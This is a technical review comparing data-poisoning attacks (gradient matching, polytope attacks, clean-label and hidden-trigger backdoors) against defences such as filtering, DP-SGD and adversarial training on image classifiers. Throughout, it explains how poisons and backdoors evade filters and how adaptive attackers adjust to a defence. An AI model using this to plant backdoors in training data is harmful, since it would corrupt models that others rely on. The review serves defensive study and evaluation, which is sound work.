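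De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, found a difference between gradient-matching poisons and clean data by looking at every depth of the network. They note that these poisons do not always stand out in the last layer, so their filter uses the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations at many points in the network. For every image, it records the mean and variance of each channel's activations at each of these layers. It then compares these statistics with the averages for each class and removes the image if the closest class does not match its label.

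The filter was tested on images of ships altered to make the network misclassify a frog. By the filter's measure, the effective poisons overlapped almost exactly with the frogs, while the few that resembled ordinary ships had failed to poison the model. Across four network architectures, the filter stopped at least 93% of the gradient-matching attacks that had worked without a defence, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of that of a model trained on clean data.

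These results cover one pair of classes and depend on a feature extractor trained on clean data. De Gaspari and colleagues leave training from scratch to future work.

They also found that EPIC reduced accuracy much more when the training set was small. When the last layer was trained on only 50 images per class, EPIC stopped every attack but reduced accuracy from 89% to 74% at best. With 30% medoids, accuracy fell to 33% or less. They believed Yang and colleagues saw no such loss in transfer learning because that team trained the last layer on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which was also used to train the feature extractor.

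### Finding the rest from two known poisons

Gradient-matching poisons also share traits that a filter can learn from examples. Han and colleagues' defence, SAGE, starts with a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate 100-class dataset, to place images of the same class close together. The defender then supplies two clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and two poisons, all 22 of them checked beforehand.

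Write $z_i$ for the features of image i, and let $v_j$ be 1 if checked image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. SAGE scores every other training image by

$$\hat v_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\cos(z_i,z_j)}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\cos(z_i,z_j)}},$$

and removes those that score at least 0.5. The number τ, learned during training, controls how much extra weight the most similar images receive. An image equally similar to all 22 would score only 0.09, so SAGE removes an image only if it is clearly closer to the known poisons.

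With a pixel bound of 16, SAGE removed 897 images, including 480 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. It did about as well at bounds of 8 and 22. The poisons can therefore be distinguished from clean images of the same class, even in the features of a network that was not trained on the dataset. Han and colleagues do not identify what the poisons have in common in those features.

Finding the first two poisons is difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this general kind. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two poisons, and one who missed 86% would have to check about 1,400. SAGE's results also depend on how the clean examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE needed about five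 known poisons and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who had prepared for it. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would probably make each one less effective.

### Hiding costs the attacker strength

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) provide direct evidence of such a tradeoff for backdoors in *Pick your Poison*. They varied the number of poisons and measured how easily a defender could detect a backdoor in a model. Their detector repairs a copy of the model using a small set of trusted images, then searches for a trigger that makes the original model misclassify images but not the repaired copy. The detection score is the chance that the detector ranks a backdoored model above a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

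| Dataset | Poisons | Trigger success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

More poisons also made the backdoor harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, repairing a model trained on 10 poisons lowered its accuracy by about one point, compared with nearly two points for 2,000 poisons. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor that survives repair or one that escapes detection, but Lukas and Kerschbaum found no poisoning attack that did both.

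The researchers also tested CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and captions. Backdoors in CLIP were easier to detect than those in a ResNet-18 but harder to remove, and repairs lowered accuracy by up to eight points. The researchers planted these backdoors by fine-tuning a model that was already trained, so poisoning the original training data might give different results.

This detector examines the finished model rather than the training images, and it searches for a trigger, which gradient matching does not use. The deep k-NN tests by Han and colleagues are more relevant. Raising the pixel bound from 8 to 22 increased the attack's success rate without a defence from 75% to 100%. The larger changes also made the poisons easier to detect, and the filter caught 56 instead of 19, but it still missed 444 of the 500.

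None of these attackers had tried to evade the filter. Borgnia and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who knew about a filter designed poisons that got past it.

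## How often attacks succeed under each defence

Published attack success rates for the same defence can vary widely. Against deep k-NN, the gradient matching attack succeeds 90% of the time in one comparison and 3% in another. Much of the disagreement comes from small samples and from differences in the pixel bound and the length of training. Some apparent successes also come with a large, sometimes unexplained, loss of clean accuracy.

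### The main comparison for gradient matching

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues tested five defences against gradient matching and averaged the results over 20 trials. They used the same setting as in their augmentation tests, with a pixel bound of 16 and 40 passes. The undefended rate below comes from their 2020 paper on strong data augmentation. The run counts are inferred from the percentages, and each 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well.

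| Defence | Poison success | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| Spectral signatures | 95% | 19 of 20 | 75–100% |
| Deep k-NN | 90% | 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| DP-SGD | 86.25% | 69 of 80 | 77–93% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 6 of 20 | 12–54% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 1 of 20 | 0–25% |

Spectral signatures and deep k-NN made no measurable difference here, and the gap between 90% and 95% is a single run. Activation clustering reduced the attack's success. If it had no effect, a gap as large as 18 successes against 6 would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 comparisons.

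The evidence that four-way mixup beats activation clustering is weak. Attacks succeeded once against mixup and six times against activation clustering. If the two defences were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference between true attack success rates of 5% and 30% would take roughly 40 trials of each defence.

Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and colleagues measured the same 90% success rate without a defence, but they generated their 20 poisoned datasets from the default random seeds of *Witches' Brew*, so they may have attacked many of the same targets. Xu and colleagues found that some targets are much easier to attack than others, so shared targets could produce similar rates.

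#### The DP-SGD figure

A success rate of 86.25% cannot come from 20 trials, where every result is a multiple of 5%. Producing it takes at least 80 runs. Geiping and colleagues used 80 runs in *Witches' Brew*, eight for each target, and Borgnia and colleagues probably did the same here. If so, the interval in the table is too narrow, because results from networks that share a target are not independent.

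The figure also appears to come from an adaptive attack, unlike the 5% for four-way mixup. The 2020 paper by Borgnia and colleagues gives both rates for each defence.

| Defence | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, noise level 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |

Four-way mixup still does better in both columns, but it leads DP-SGD by 31 points against an adaptive attacker, compared with 81 points in *DP-InstaHide*. Mixup also lowers clean accuracy by about four points more than DP-SGD does, and DP-SGD with more noise does better than mixup against the adaptive attack.

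Borgnia and colleagues also clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole, because their network's batch normalisation layers mix information between images. Unlike standard DP-SGD, this does not limit each example's influence.

#### One group of collaborators

Much of the evidence comes from people who work together. Liam Fowl and Tom Goldstein co-wrote *Witches' Brew*, both augmentation papers, *Sleeper Agent* and *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They therefore helped develop the attack, the augmentation defence and most of the tests that compare it with other defences. They also co-wrote the deep k-NN paper, so in *DP-InstaHide* they reported the failure of a filter they had helped design. Still, researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so tests by other groups are valuable.

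### Tests by other groups

Three other groups have tested these defences against gradient matching on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Each group was also presenting its own new defence. The table shows how often the poisoning succeeded, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Pixel bound | Passes | Trials | No defence | Spectral signatures | Deep k-NN | Activation clustering | DP-SGD |
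|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 40 | 100 | 25% (92.5%) | 17% (90.1%) | 21% (91.9%) | 9% (84.2%) | 2% (70.3%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 200 | 100 | 45% (95.0%) | 10% (93.0%) | not tested | 11% (90.9%) | 2% (80.7%) |
| *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* | 16 | 40 | 100 | 65% (92.3%) | not tested | 3% (86.3%) | not tested | 4% (76.0%) |
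| Han and colleagues | 16 | 200 | 20 | 95% (94.9%) | not tested | 10% (90.1%) | not tested | not tested |

#### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures did much better in the 200-pass test than in *DP-InstaHide*. The defence cut the attack's success from 45% to 10%, a drop far too large to be chance with 100 trials, and lowered accuracy by only two points. Yang and colleagues do not say how many poisons it removed.

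The lower pixel bound is one possible reason. An attack that works less than half the time is already weak, so losing a few important poisons may be enough to stop it. With a bound of 16, the attack may still work after the same loss.

The filter's results also depend on how the defender trains the final network. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) tested it on 24 CIFAR-10 backdoor scenarios. The filter stopped one attack when the final network trained for 100 passes over the data and nine when it trained for 200.

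#### Deep k-NN

The low attack success rates under deep k-NN are hard to attribute to the filter. In the test from *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, it removed 464 clean images and only 31 of the 500 poisons. The removed images made up 1% of the training set, yet clean accuracy fell by six points. In the test by Han and colleagues, accuracy fell by nearly five points after the filter removed even fewer images.

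Both groups may have trained the defended networks differently from the undefended ones. Results from Tiny ImageNet support this explanation. When Han and colleagues applied deep k-NN, it removed about 220 of 100,000 images and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.8%. Their own filter, SAGE, removed 187 images and accuracy did not fall.

A change in training could also have weakened the attack. In the CIFAR-10 test by Han and colleagues, Meta-Sift removed only 51 of 500 poisons, but the attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 40%. In the 40-pass test by Yang and colleagues, deep k-NN hardly changed accuracy and lowered the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

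#### DP-SGD

DP-SGD reduced the attack's success to between 2% and 4% in these tests, but clean accuracy fell by 14 to 22 points. These figures do not contradict those in *DP-InstaHide*, where weak noise preserved accuracy but barely reduced the attack's success.

#### When only the last layer trains

De Gaspari and colleagues tested the filters in transfer learning, using 50 clean images per class and a poisoning budget of 14%. They counted only attacks that had worked without a defence. Averaged over four architectures, gradient matching still succeeded 48% of the time after deep k-NN and 66% after spectral signatures. Clean accuracy was 87.4% with deep k-NN and 64.6% with spectral signatures, compared with 89.6% for a network trained on clean data.

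Spectral signatures removes more images when the defender expects more poisons. De Gaspari and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often against this filter as the poisoning budget rose above about 8%. They attribute this to the filter discarding so much of the small training set that the network performed worse overall.

### Why activation clustering appears to work

Activation clustering should detect few of the poisons in a gradient-matching attack, because they do not form a group. The 30% attack success rate reported for it in *DP-InstaHide* is therefore surprising, and the table does not include clean accuracy. Souri and colleagues did report clean accuracy when they tested *Sleeper Agent*, a hidden-trigger attack built on gradient matching. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning budget of 1% and a pixel bound of 16.

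| Defence | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92.3% |
| Mixup | 70% | 91.3% |
| STRIP | 63% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial training | 53% | 88.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 37% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | 15% | 72.4% |
| DP-SGD | 13% | 70.0% |

STRIP overlays other images on each test input and rejects the input if the network's predictions stay too consistent. The standard errors are between 4 and 11 points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

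Activation clustering stops the attack almost as often as DP-SGD here and damages the model almost as much, raising the error rate on ordinary images from about 8% to 28%. Spectral signatures stops fewer attacks but lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Souri and colleagues do not report how many images activation clustering discarded. It must have been far more than the 500 poisons, because removing 1% of the data could not lower accuracy by 20 points. In Chen and colleagues' original tests, the smaller cluster held between 30% and 47% of a clean class. At those rates, a filter that deleted the smaller cluster from every class would discard 15,000 to 23,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, nearly all of them clean.

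Accuracy probably depends on which kinds of images a defence removes as well as how many. In Han and colleagues' tests, EPIC discarded 40% of CIFAR-10, and accuracy was still about 88%. Deleting a cluster, however, removes images that the network represents similarly. This might remove most airplanes seen against the sky, for example, and leave the network few such images to learn from.

Such a filter can lower the measured success of an attack without identifying any poisons. It removes some poisons by chance. Retraining also takes fewer steps because each pass covers fewer images, and gradient matching works less well when training is short. A damaged network may also give the target a wrong label other than the one the attacker intended, which counts as a failed attack.

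In the tests that trained models from scratch and reported accuracy, activation clustering substantially reduced an attack's success only when clean accuracy fell by at least four points. In some backdoor tests, accuracy fell but the attack still worked.

### Feature collision and polytope attacks

Filters are more likely to work against feature collision, convex polytope and bullseye polytope, which place poisons near the target in feature space, but the results vary widely. All the tests below start from a trained network, and in most of them the victim retrains only the last layer.

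The table shows how often feature collision succeeded.

| Test | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues, 50 poisons | 100%* | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| Borgnia and colleagues, 20 trials | 80% | 70% | 45% | not tested |
| De Gaspari and colleagues, four architectures | 100%* | 3% | not tested | 8% |
| Han and colleagues, 500 poisons, bound 16 | 25% | not tested | not tested | 10% |

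\* These tests counted only attacks that worked without a defence.

For comparison, mixup and CutMix each cut the success rate of feature collision attacks to 5% in tests by Borgnia and colleagues.

| Test | Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues, 5 poisons | Convex | 100%* | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| Borgnia and colleagues, 20 trials | Convex | 95% | 90% | 75% | not tested |
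| Geiping and colleagues, 500 poisons | Bullseye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| De Gaspari and colleagues, four architectures | Bullseye | 100%* | 55% | not tested | 66% |
| *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, 500 poisons | Bullseye | 100% | not tested | not tested | 25% |
| Han and colleagues, 500 poisons, bound 16 | Bullseye | 100% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

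*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* reports the best results for spectral signatures and activation clustering. Both filters stopped all 20 bullseye-polytope attacks, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the undefended 92%. Geiping and colleagues describe this setting as ideal for filters, because many poisons cluster around one target. Where a filter needed the number of poisons, they also supplied the exact figure, which a real defender would not know.

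By contrast, DP-SGD left bullseye polytope succeeding 85% of the time in the same test, even with enough noise to reduce accuracy to 70%. But in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, DP-SGD reduced the attack's success to 7% and kept accuracy at 94%. One likely reason for the difference is that Geiping and colleagues clipped whole batches, while the other test used Opacus, a standard DP-SGD library that clips each example.

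#### Deep k-NN's perfect record

Deep k-NN stopped every attack in the paper that introduced it, but produced no net reduction in successful attacks when *DP-InstaHide* tested it. The two tests differed in almost every condition that affects the filter's performance.

| | Peri and colleagues | Borgnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Feature collision, convex polytope | Gradient matching |
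| Where the poisons lie | Near the target's class | Mostly within their own class |
| Poisons per attack | 50 or 5 | 500 |
| Victim's training | Starts from a trained network | From scratch |
| Network that supplies the features | Trained only on clean data | Probably trained on the poisoned data |

The number of poisons can affect whether deep k-NN works, even against the kind of attack it was built for. De Gaspari and colleagues found that it generally worked at low poisoning budgets but quickly failed as the budget grew. Peri and colleagues' rule is to use more than twice as many neighbours as there are poisons, which was easy to follow with five poisons per convex-polytope attack. If the 14% budget in De Gaspari and colleagues' test refers to the 500 clean images, there were 70 poisons, and the filter would need more than 140 neighbours, nearly three times the number of clean images in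 a class.

The later bullseye-polytope tests also used less favourable settings. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* ran deep k-NN with 500 neighbours, half the recommended minimum for 500 poisons. The defence still removed 431 poisons, but the remaining 69 let the attack succeed a quarter of the time.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Spectral signatures and activation clustering became known for finding mislabelled backdoor images, but they do much worse when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. The table adds results for other defences on the three patch tests in which CutMix did well. These tests used the random patch that Borgnia and colleagues put on 10% of a class, and the checkerboard and Firefox logo that Geiping and colleagues put on 5% of the training set (half of one class). Clean accuracy is in brackets.

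| Defence | Random patch | Checkerboard | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% (94.3%) | 70% (91.8%) | 80% (91.7%) |
| Spectral signatures | 48% (92.3%) | 69% (77.3%) | 84% (77.4%) |
| Activation clustering | 44% (89.4%) | 80% (81.1%) | 87% (80.4%) |
| Deep k-NN | not tested | 73% (91.3%) | 77% (91.0%) |
| DP-SGD | not tested | 50% (69.3%) | 94% (69.2%) |
| CutMix | 7% (95.1%) | 26% (91.4%) | 26% (91.2%) |

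None of the filters clearly reduced the success of any of these backdoors. Spectral signatures also lowered accuracy by more than 14 points in the two tests by Geiping and colleagues. With the number of poisons set to 2,500, the original method would remove 3,750 of the 5,000 images in every class, and training on the remaining quarter of the data would explain the loss.

*DP-InstaHide* also covers the clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors, with 20 trials each.

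| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 60% | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 65% | 55% | 20% | 10% |

The four filter results are all compatible with no effect, but CutMix's are not. The undefended success rates are puzzlingly high, because Schwarzschild and colleagues measured at most 10% for these two attacks in their common test. Borgnia and colleagues used the same software and say they used its proposed settings, but they may have run the attacks under the easier conditions of the original experiments.

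The most recent comparison uses stronger clean-label backdoors. Han and colleagues poisoned 10% of one class in CIFAR-10 and averaged ten runs for each attack. They tested *Narcissus* and three versions of Wicked Oddities, each with a different trigger. Wicked Oddities selects which images to poison instead of picking them at random.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
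|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91% (95.2%) | 4% (90.2%) | 12% (90.5%) | 13% (92.8%) |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 90% (94.7%) | 89% (94.7%) | 90% (94.3%) | 27% (94.9%) |
| Wicked Oddities, blended trigger | 94% (94.7%) | 94% (94.5%) | 56% (94.3%) | 46% (94.7%) |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 94% (94.5%) | 94% (94.1%) | 76% (94.0%) | 34% (94.0%) |

Activation clustering worked only against *Narcissus*, and accuracy fell by five points. SPECTRE helped against three of the four attacks, but two of those still succeeded more than half the time. Among the filters in the table, SAGE did best against the Wicked Oddities attacks, though it had the advantage of starting with two known poisons. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 10% or less, but its clean accuracy was only 46% to 55%.

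### Adversarial training against poisons

The protection from ordinary adversarial training varies widely. With a pixel bound of 4, Souri and colleagues found that it cut *Sleeper Agent*'s success rate from 85% to 53%, with 89% clean accuracy. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* reports a drop from 35% to 6% for the same attack and bound, with 69% accuracy. In that paper's tests, adversarial training hardly affected bullseye polytope, which still succeeded 96% of the time.

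The main setting in the *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* version is the share of each batch that the defender poisons. Yang and colleagues tested three values of this share against gradient matching, and Geiping and colleagues tested the same three against bullseye polytope while training only the last layer. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Share of each batch poisoned | Gradient matching, bound 8 | Gradient matching, bound 16 | Bullseye polytope, bound 16 |
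|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% (92.5%) | 90% (92.0%) | 100% (92.0%) |
| 25% | 4% (91.5%) | 35% (91.2%) | 90% (91.2%) |
| 50% | 1% (90.7%) | 10% (90.6%) | 70% (89.8%) |
| 75% | 0% (88.0%) | 0% (88.0%) | 10% (88.6%) |

Poisoning half of each batch stopped most gradient-matching attacks and lowered accuracy by less than two points. In the bullseye-polytope test, only the defence's strongest setting worked well. Retraining just the last layer leaves the defence less of the network to change, and Geiping and colleagues chose a test setup that favours filters.

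A network trained against one attack may remain vulnerable to others. To test this, Geiping and colleagues trained networks against gradient matching and then attacked them in other ways, adapting each attack to the defence where they could.

| Attack | Victim's training | No defence | Trained against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 70% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | All layers, from a trained network | 80% | 8% |
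| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 56% | 3% |

In the last-layer tests of feature collision, bullseye polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor, training against gradient matching worked better than training against the attack being tested. Geiping and colleagues compare this to ordinary adversarial training, where training against the strongest attack also protects against weaker ones.

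Some of the protection remains when another developer adapts the network. Geiping and colleagues trained a network with the defence, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without the defence. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time against the retrained network.

The defence also has to assume a limit on how far the attacker can change each pixel, and larger changes might get past it. Accuracy may suffer more on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that poisoning half of each batch reduced clean accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5%. Bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 40% to zero, but they tested only ten poisoned datasets, so the drop could be due to chance.

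## Why differential privacy protects little against gradient matching

DP-SGD limits how much any one training example can change a model. Gradient matching uses 500 examples, none of which has to change the model much on its own. A guarantee about one example gives almost no protection against 500 that push the model in the same direction, and clipping and noise do not remove an effect that so many gradients share. The best-known tests used a version of DP-SGD with no meaningful privacy guarantee, so they are weak evidence about private training in general.

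### The guarantee runs out long before 500 poisons

Under the bound that Ma and colleagues proved, m poisons cannot reduce the attacker's average cost below $e^{-m\varepsilon}$ times its value on clean data. For 500 poisons to leave at least half of that cost, ε has to satisfy

$$e^{-500\varepsilon}\ \ge\ \tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{500}\approx 0.0014 .$$

Researchers usually train private networks with an ε between 1 and 8, roughly 700 to 5,800 times too large. The table shows the bound for an attack whose cost starts at its maximum of 1.

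| ε | Fewest poisons that could halve the cost (δ = 0) | Lowest possible cost with 500 poisons, δ = 0 | The same with δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 | 496 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 70 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 7 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | practically 0 | 0 |

The δ that DP-SGD needs makes little difference here, because ε has already used up the guarantee.

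These figures count an altered image as one change. The definition that Abadi and colleagues use counts it as two, which lowers the limit on ε to 0.0007. The attack that starts from generated images is more efficient, succeeding 70% of the time with 50 poisons, but a guarantee against 50 poisons would still need an ε of about 0.014.

### Many small pushes add up

Clipping shortens a gradient but keeps its direction, and gradient matching depends on that direction. In the two-parameter example of the attack, the four poisons had gradients of (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their sum was (4, 0), which points in exactly the target's direction. If the defender clips each gradient to a length of 2, they become (0.63, 1.90), (0.63, −1.90), (0.89, 1.79) and (0.89, −1.79). Their sum is now (3.05, 0), which is about a quarter shorter but points in the same direction.

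Noise is a more serious obstacle, but its direction is random at every step, so over a long training run it mostly cancels out and the poisons' effect on the model remains.

An idealised version of the usual CIFAR-10 test shows the size of the difference. The victim trains on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisons, in batches of 128 for 40 passes, which takes about 15,600 steps. Suppose every poison's gradient points exactly in the target's direction and has length C, the most clipping allows.

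An average batch contains 1.28 poisons. After the defender divides by 128, they move the average gradient by 0.01C at each step. Over the whole run, the push adds up to

$$15{,}600\times 0.01\,C\ \approx\ 156\,C .$$

With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of C/128 at each step. Independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so over the whole run it comes to

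$$\sqrt{15{,}600}\times\frac{C}{128}\ \approx\ 1\,C .$$

The push is therefore about 160 times as large as the noise. More generally, for m poisons, N images, batches of L, E passes over the data and a noise multiplier of σ, the ratio is

$$\frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{E\,L}{N}} .$$

A single poison pushes only 0.32 times as hard as the noise, so the noise hides it well. Differential privacy is designed to hide the influence of single examples, and standard privacy accounting would give this run a respectable ε of about 2. Three poisons together push about as hard as the noise, and 500 push far harder.

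The defender could raise the noise multiplier to about 160, but then the network would also lose much of what it should learn. For example, the gradients of 500 clean photographs of trucks from behind may also share a direction. DP-SGD does not distinguish these photographs from 500 poisons, so noise that hides the poisons' gradients would hide theirs too.

#### What the idealised case leaves out

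Real poisons are much less effective than this because their gradients align only partly with the target's, and the push is proportional to the cosine between them. However, an average cosine of only 0.006 would be enough to match the noise.

The learning rate schedule also lowers the ratio, from about 160 to about 100. Geiping and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth after 14, 24 and 35 passes, so most of the movement happens in the first 14, when the noise has had less time to cancel.

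Poison gradients also get shorter as the network learns to classify the poisons, while the noise stays the same size. The gradients' directions change too as the network's parameters change. DP-SGD adds noise to all of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters. The noise adds up to only 1C along any single direction, but it moves the network by about 3,300C over all directions together. The attacker made the poisons on a network trained without that noise, so they may match the target's gradient poorly at the parameters a network reaches when trained with it.

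Clean images usually have gradients that oppose the target's. There are 99 clean images for every poison, so if all the gradients were equally long, an average cosine of just −0.01 between the clean gradients and the target's would cancel even perfectly aligned poisons. Whether the attack succeeds depends at least as much on the balance between clean and poison gradients as on the noise.

The calculation therefore cannot predict how often gradient matching will beat DP-SGD, but it does show that a better proof would not make the guarantee strong enough to rule out the attack. A privacy guarantee has to hold for any training set, including one with 500 perfectly aligned gradients, and at ordinary noise levels those gradients would clearly change the model. Tighter analyses, such as the one in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*,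 can certify predictions against somewhat more changed examples, but not against hundreds at that noise level.

### Clipping the batch instead of the example

Standard DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before adding the gradients together. In the best-known tests of gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues and Borgnia and colleagues instead averaged the gradients across the whole batch, then clipped the average to a length of 1. *DP-InstaHide* notes that this was necessary because the ResNet-18 used batch normalisation, which leaves no separate gradient for each image. Private training normally replaces batch normalisation with layers that process each image separately.

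The order makes a large difference. In the earlier DP-SGD example, a batch contained two clean gradients, (3, 4) and (−1, 2), and one long poison gradient, (60, −80). The clipping norm was 5.

| Method | Average without the poison | Average with the poison | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip each example | (0.7, 2.0) | (1.7, 0.7) | 1.7 |
| Clip the whole batch | (0.7, 2.0) | (3.2, −3.8) | 6.4 |

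Clipping each example's gradient limits how far the poison can move the average to a third of the clipping norm. If the defender instead clips the gradient of the whole batch, the poison still determines the average's direction and moves the average by more than the clipping norm.

*DataGuard* (2026), a paper on private training in federated learning, shows that if the defender clips a batch's gradient to length C, changing the data can move the clipped gradient by as much as 2C, by reversing its direction. Batch clipping can still give a privacy guarantee, but only with enough noise to hide a change of that size.

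#### How much noise the tests added

The papers do not measure noise on the same scale. Hong and colleagues clipped each example's gradient and report a noise multiplier. The noise they added to the sum of a batch's gradients had a standard deviation equal to this multiplier times the clipping norm. With a multiplier of 0.01, a clipping norm of 4 and batches of 100, the noise in the average gradient had a standard deviation of 0.0004.

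Borgnia and colleagues also report a noise level of 0.01, but it appears to be the standard deviation in each coordinate of the average gradient, which is 25 times as much. They do not give a formula. The clipping norm was 1, so the figure would be the same if they meant a multiple of that norm. (The appendix of *DP-InstaHide* lists noise levels of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.001, none of which is the 0.01 in its results. At least one of these is probably a misprint.)

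The table shows what noise of 0.01 is worth under each kind of clipping, for batches of 128, 40 passes and δ = 0.00001.

| | Whole batch clipped to 1 | Each example clipped to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one image can move the average gradient | 2 | 0.0078 |
| Noise of 0.01 as a multiple of that | 0.005 | 1.28 |
| ε for the whole run | about 800,000 | a little over 1 |

Noise that would give a strong privacy guarantee with standard clipping gives a useless one with batch clipping. Even the figure of 800,000 overstates the protection, because batch normalisation layers also store running averages of the training data's activations. The finished network keeps these averages without any added noise, so strictly there is no guarantee.

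The tests therefore show how gradient matching fares against training with clipped, noisy gradients. If that training fails to stop the attack, it does not follow that differential privacy would fail too.

Standard clipping would probably not weaken the poisons much directly, because their gradients are not unusually long, but it would have a large indirect effect. The gradients in a batch point in many directions, so the average of 128 clipped gradients is usually much shorter than C. The same noise then obscures more of what the network learns from both clean images and poisons. This would explain why networks trained from scratch reach only about 56% accuracy at ε = 1, while the batch-clipped network reached 91% with a similar amount of noise.

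### Success at each noise level

Borgnia and colleagues tested two noise levels, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a pixel bound of 16.

| Noise level | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

At the lower level, the defence lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point but hardly works. At the higher level, it stops an unprepared attacker almost completely but raises the error rate on ordinary images from 7.9% to 18.4%.

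The drop from 77% to 1% is much steeper than the idealised calculation suggests. With five times as much noise, the push from perfectly aligned poisons would still be about 25 times as large as the noise. More likely, the noise stops the network from learning fine detail. To misclassify one airplane and still recognise the others, a network needs an irregular decision boundary around the target, and a network that gets 18% of ordinary images wrong may not be able to learn one.

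Each time the adaptive attacker compares the poisons' gradient with the target's, they first clip the poisons' gradient and add fresh random noise to it, as the defender will. This takes little effort, and the resulting poisons still match the target reasonably well when there is noise. The strategy raises the success rate at the higher noise level from 1% to 40%. Geiping and colleagues call it naive, and a more sophisticated one might do better.

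In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues varied the noise over a wider range and found that reducing poison success below 15% lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points. This seems to conflict with the 1% success that Borgnia and colleagues report for a loss of about 10 points. The two results are consistent if the 15% refers to the adaptive attack, which still worked 40% of the time after the 10-point loss. Even so, Geiping and colleagues describe strong differential privacy as the only existing defence that partly worked against their attack.

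The two other groups that tested DP-SGD against gradient matching found that the attack succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, with a similar loss of accuracy. The test in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* is closest to standard DP-SGD because it clipped each example's gradient. Neither group used an adaptive attack.

Hong and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD reduces accuracy so much partly because it adds the same amount of noise throughout training. Gradients get shorter as the network learns, so the noise does increasing damage. They propose, but did not test, scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass. An attacker would have to poison a large part of the data to influence that average. This change would give up the privacy guarantee, but that matters little to a defender because the guarantee covers only a few poisons anyway.

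### The case for private training

Supporters of differential privacy can reply that the bound is a poor guide to practice because it covers the worst possible attack, while real attackers have to use images that still look correctly labelled. Ma and colleagues never reached the bound with their own attacks, and Borgnia and colleagues note that the protection is usually better than the theory guarantees.

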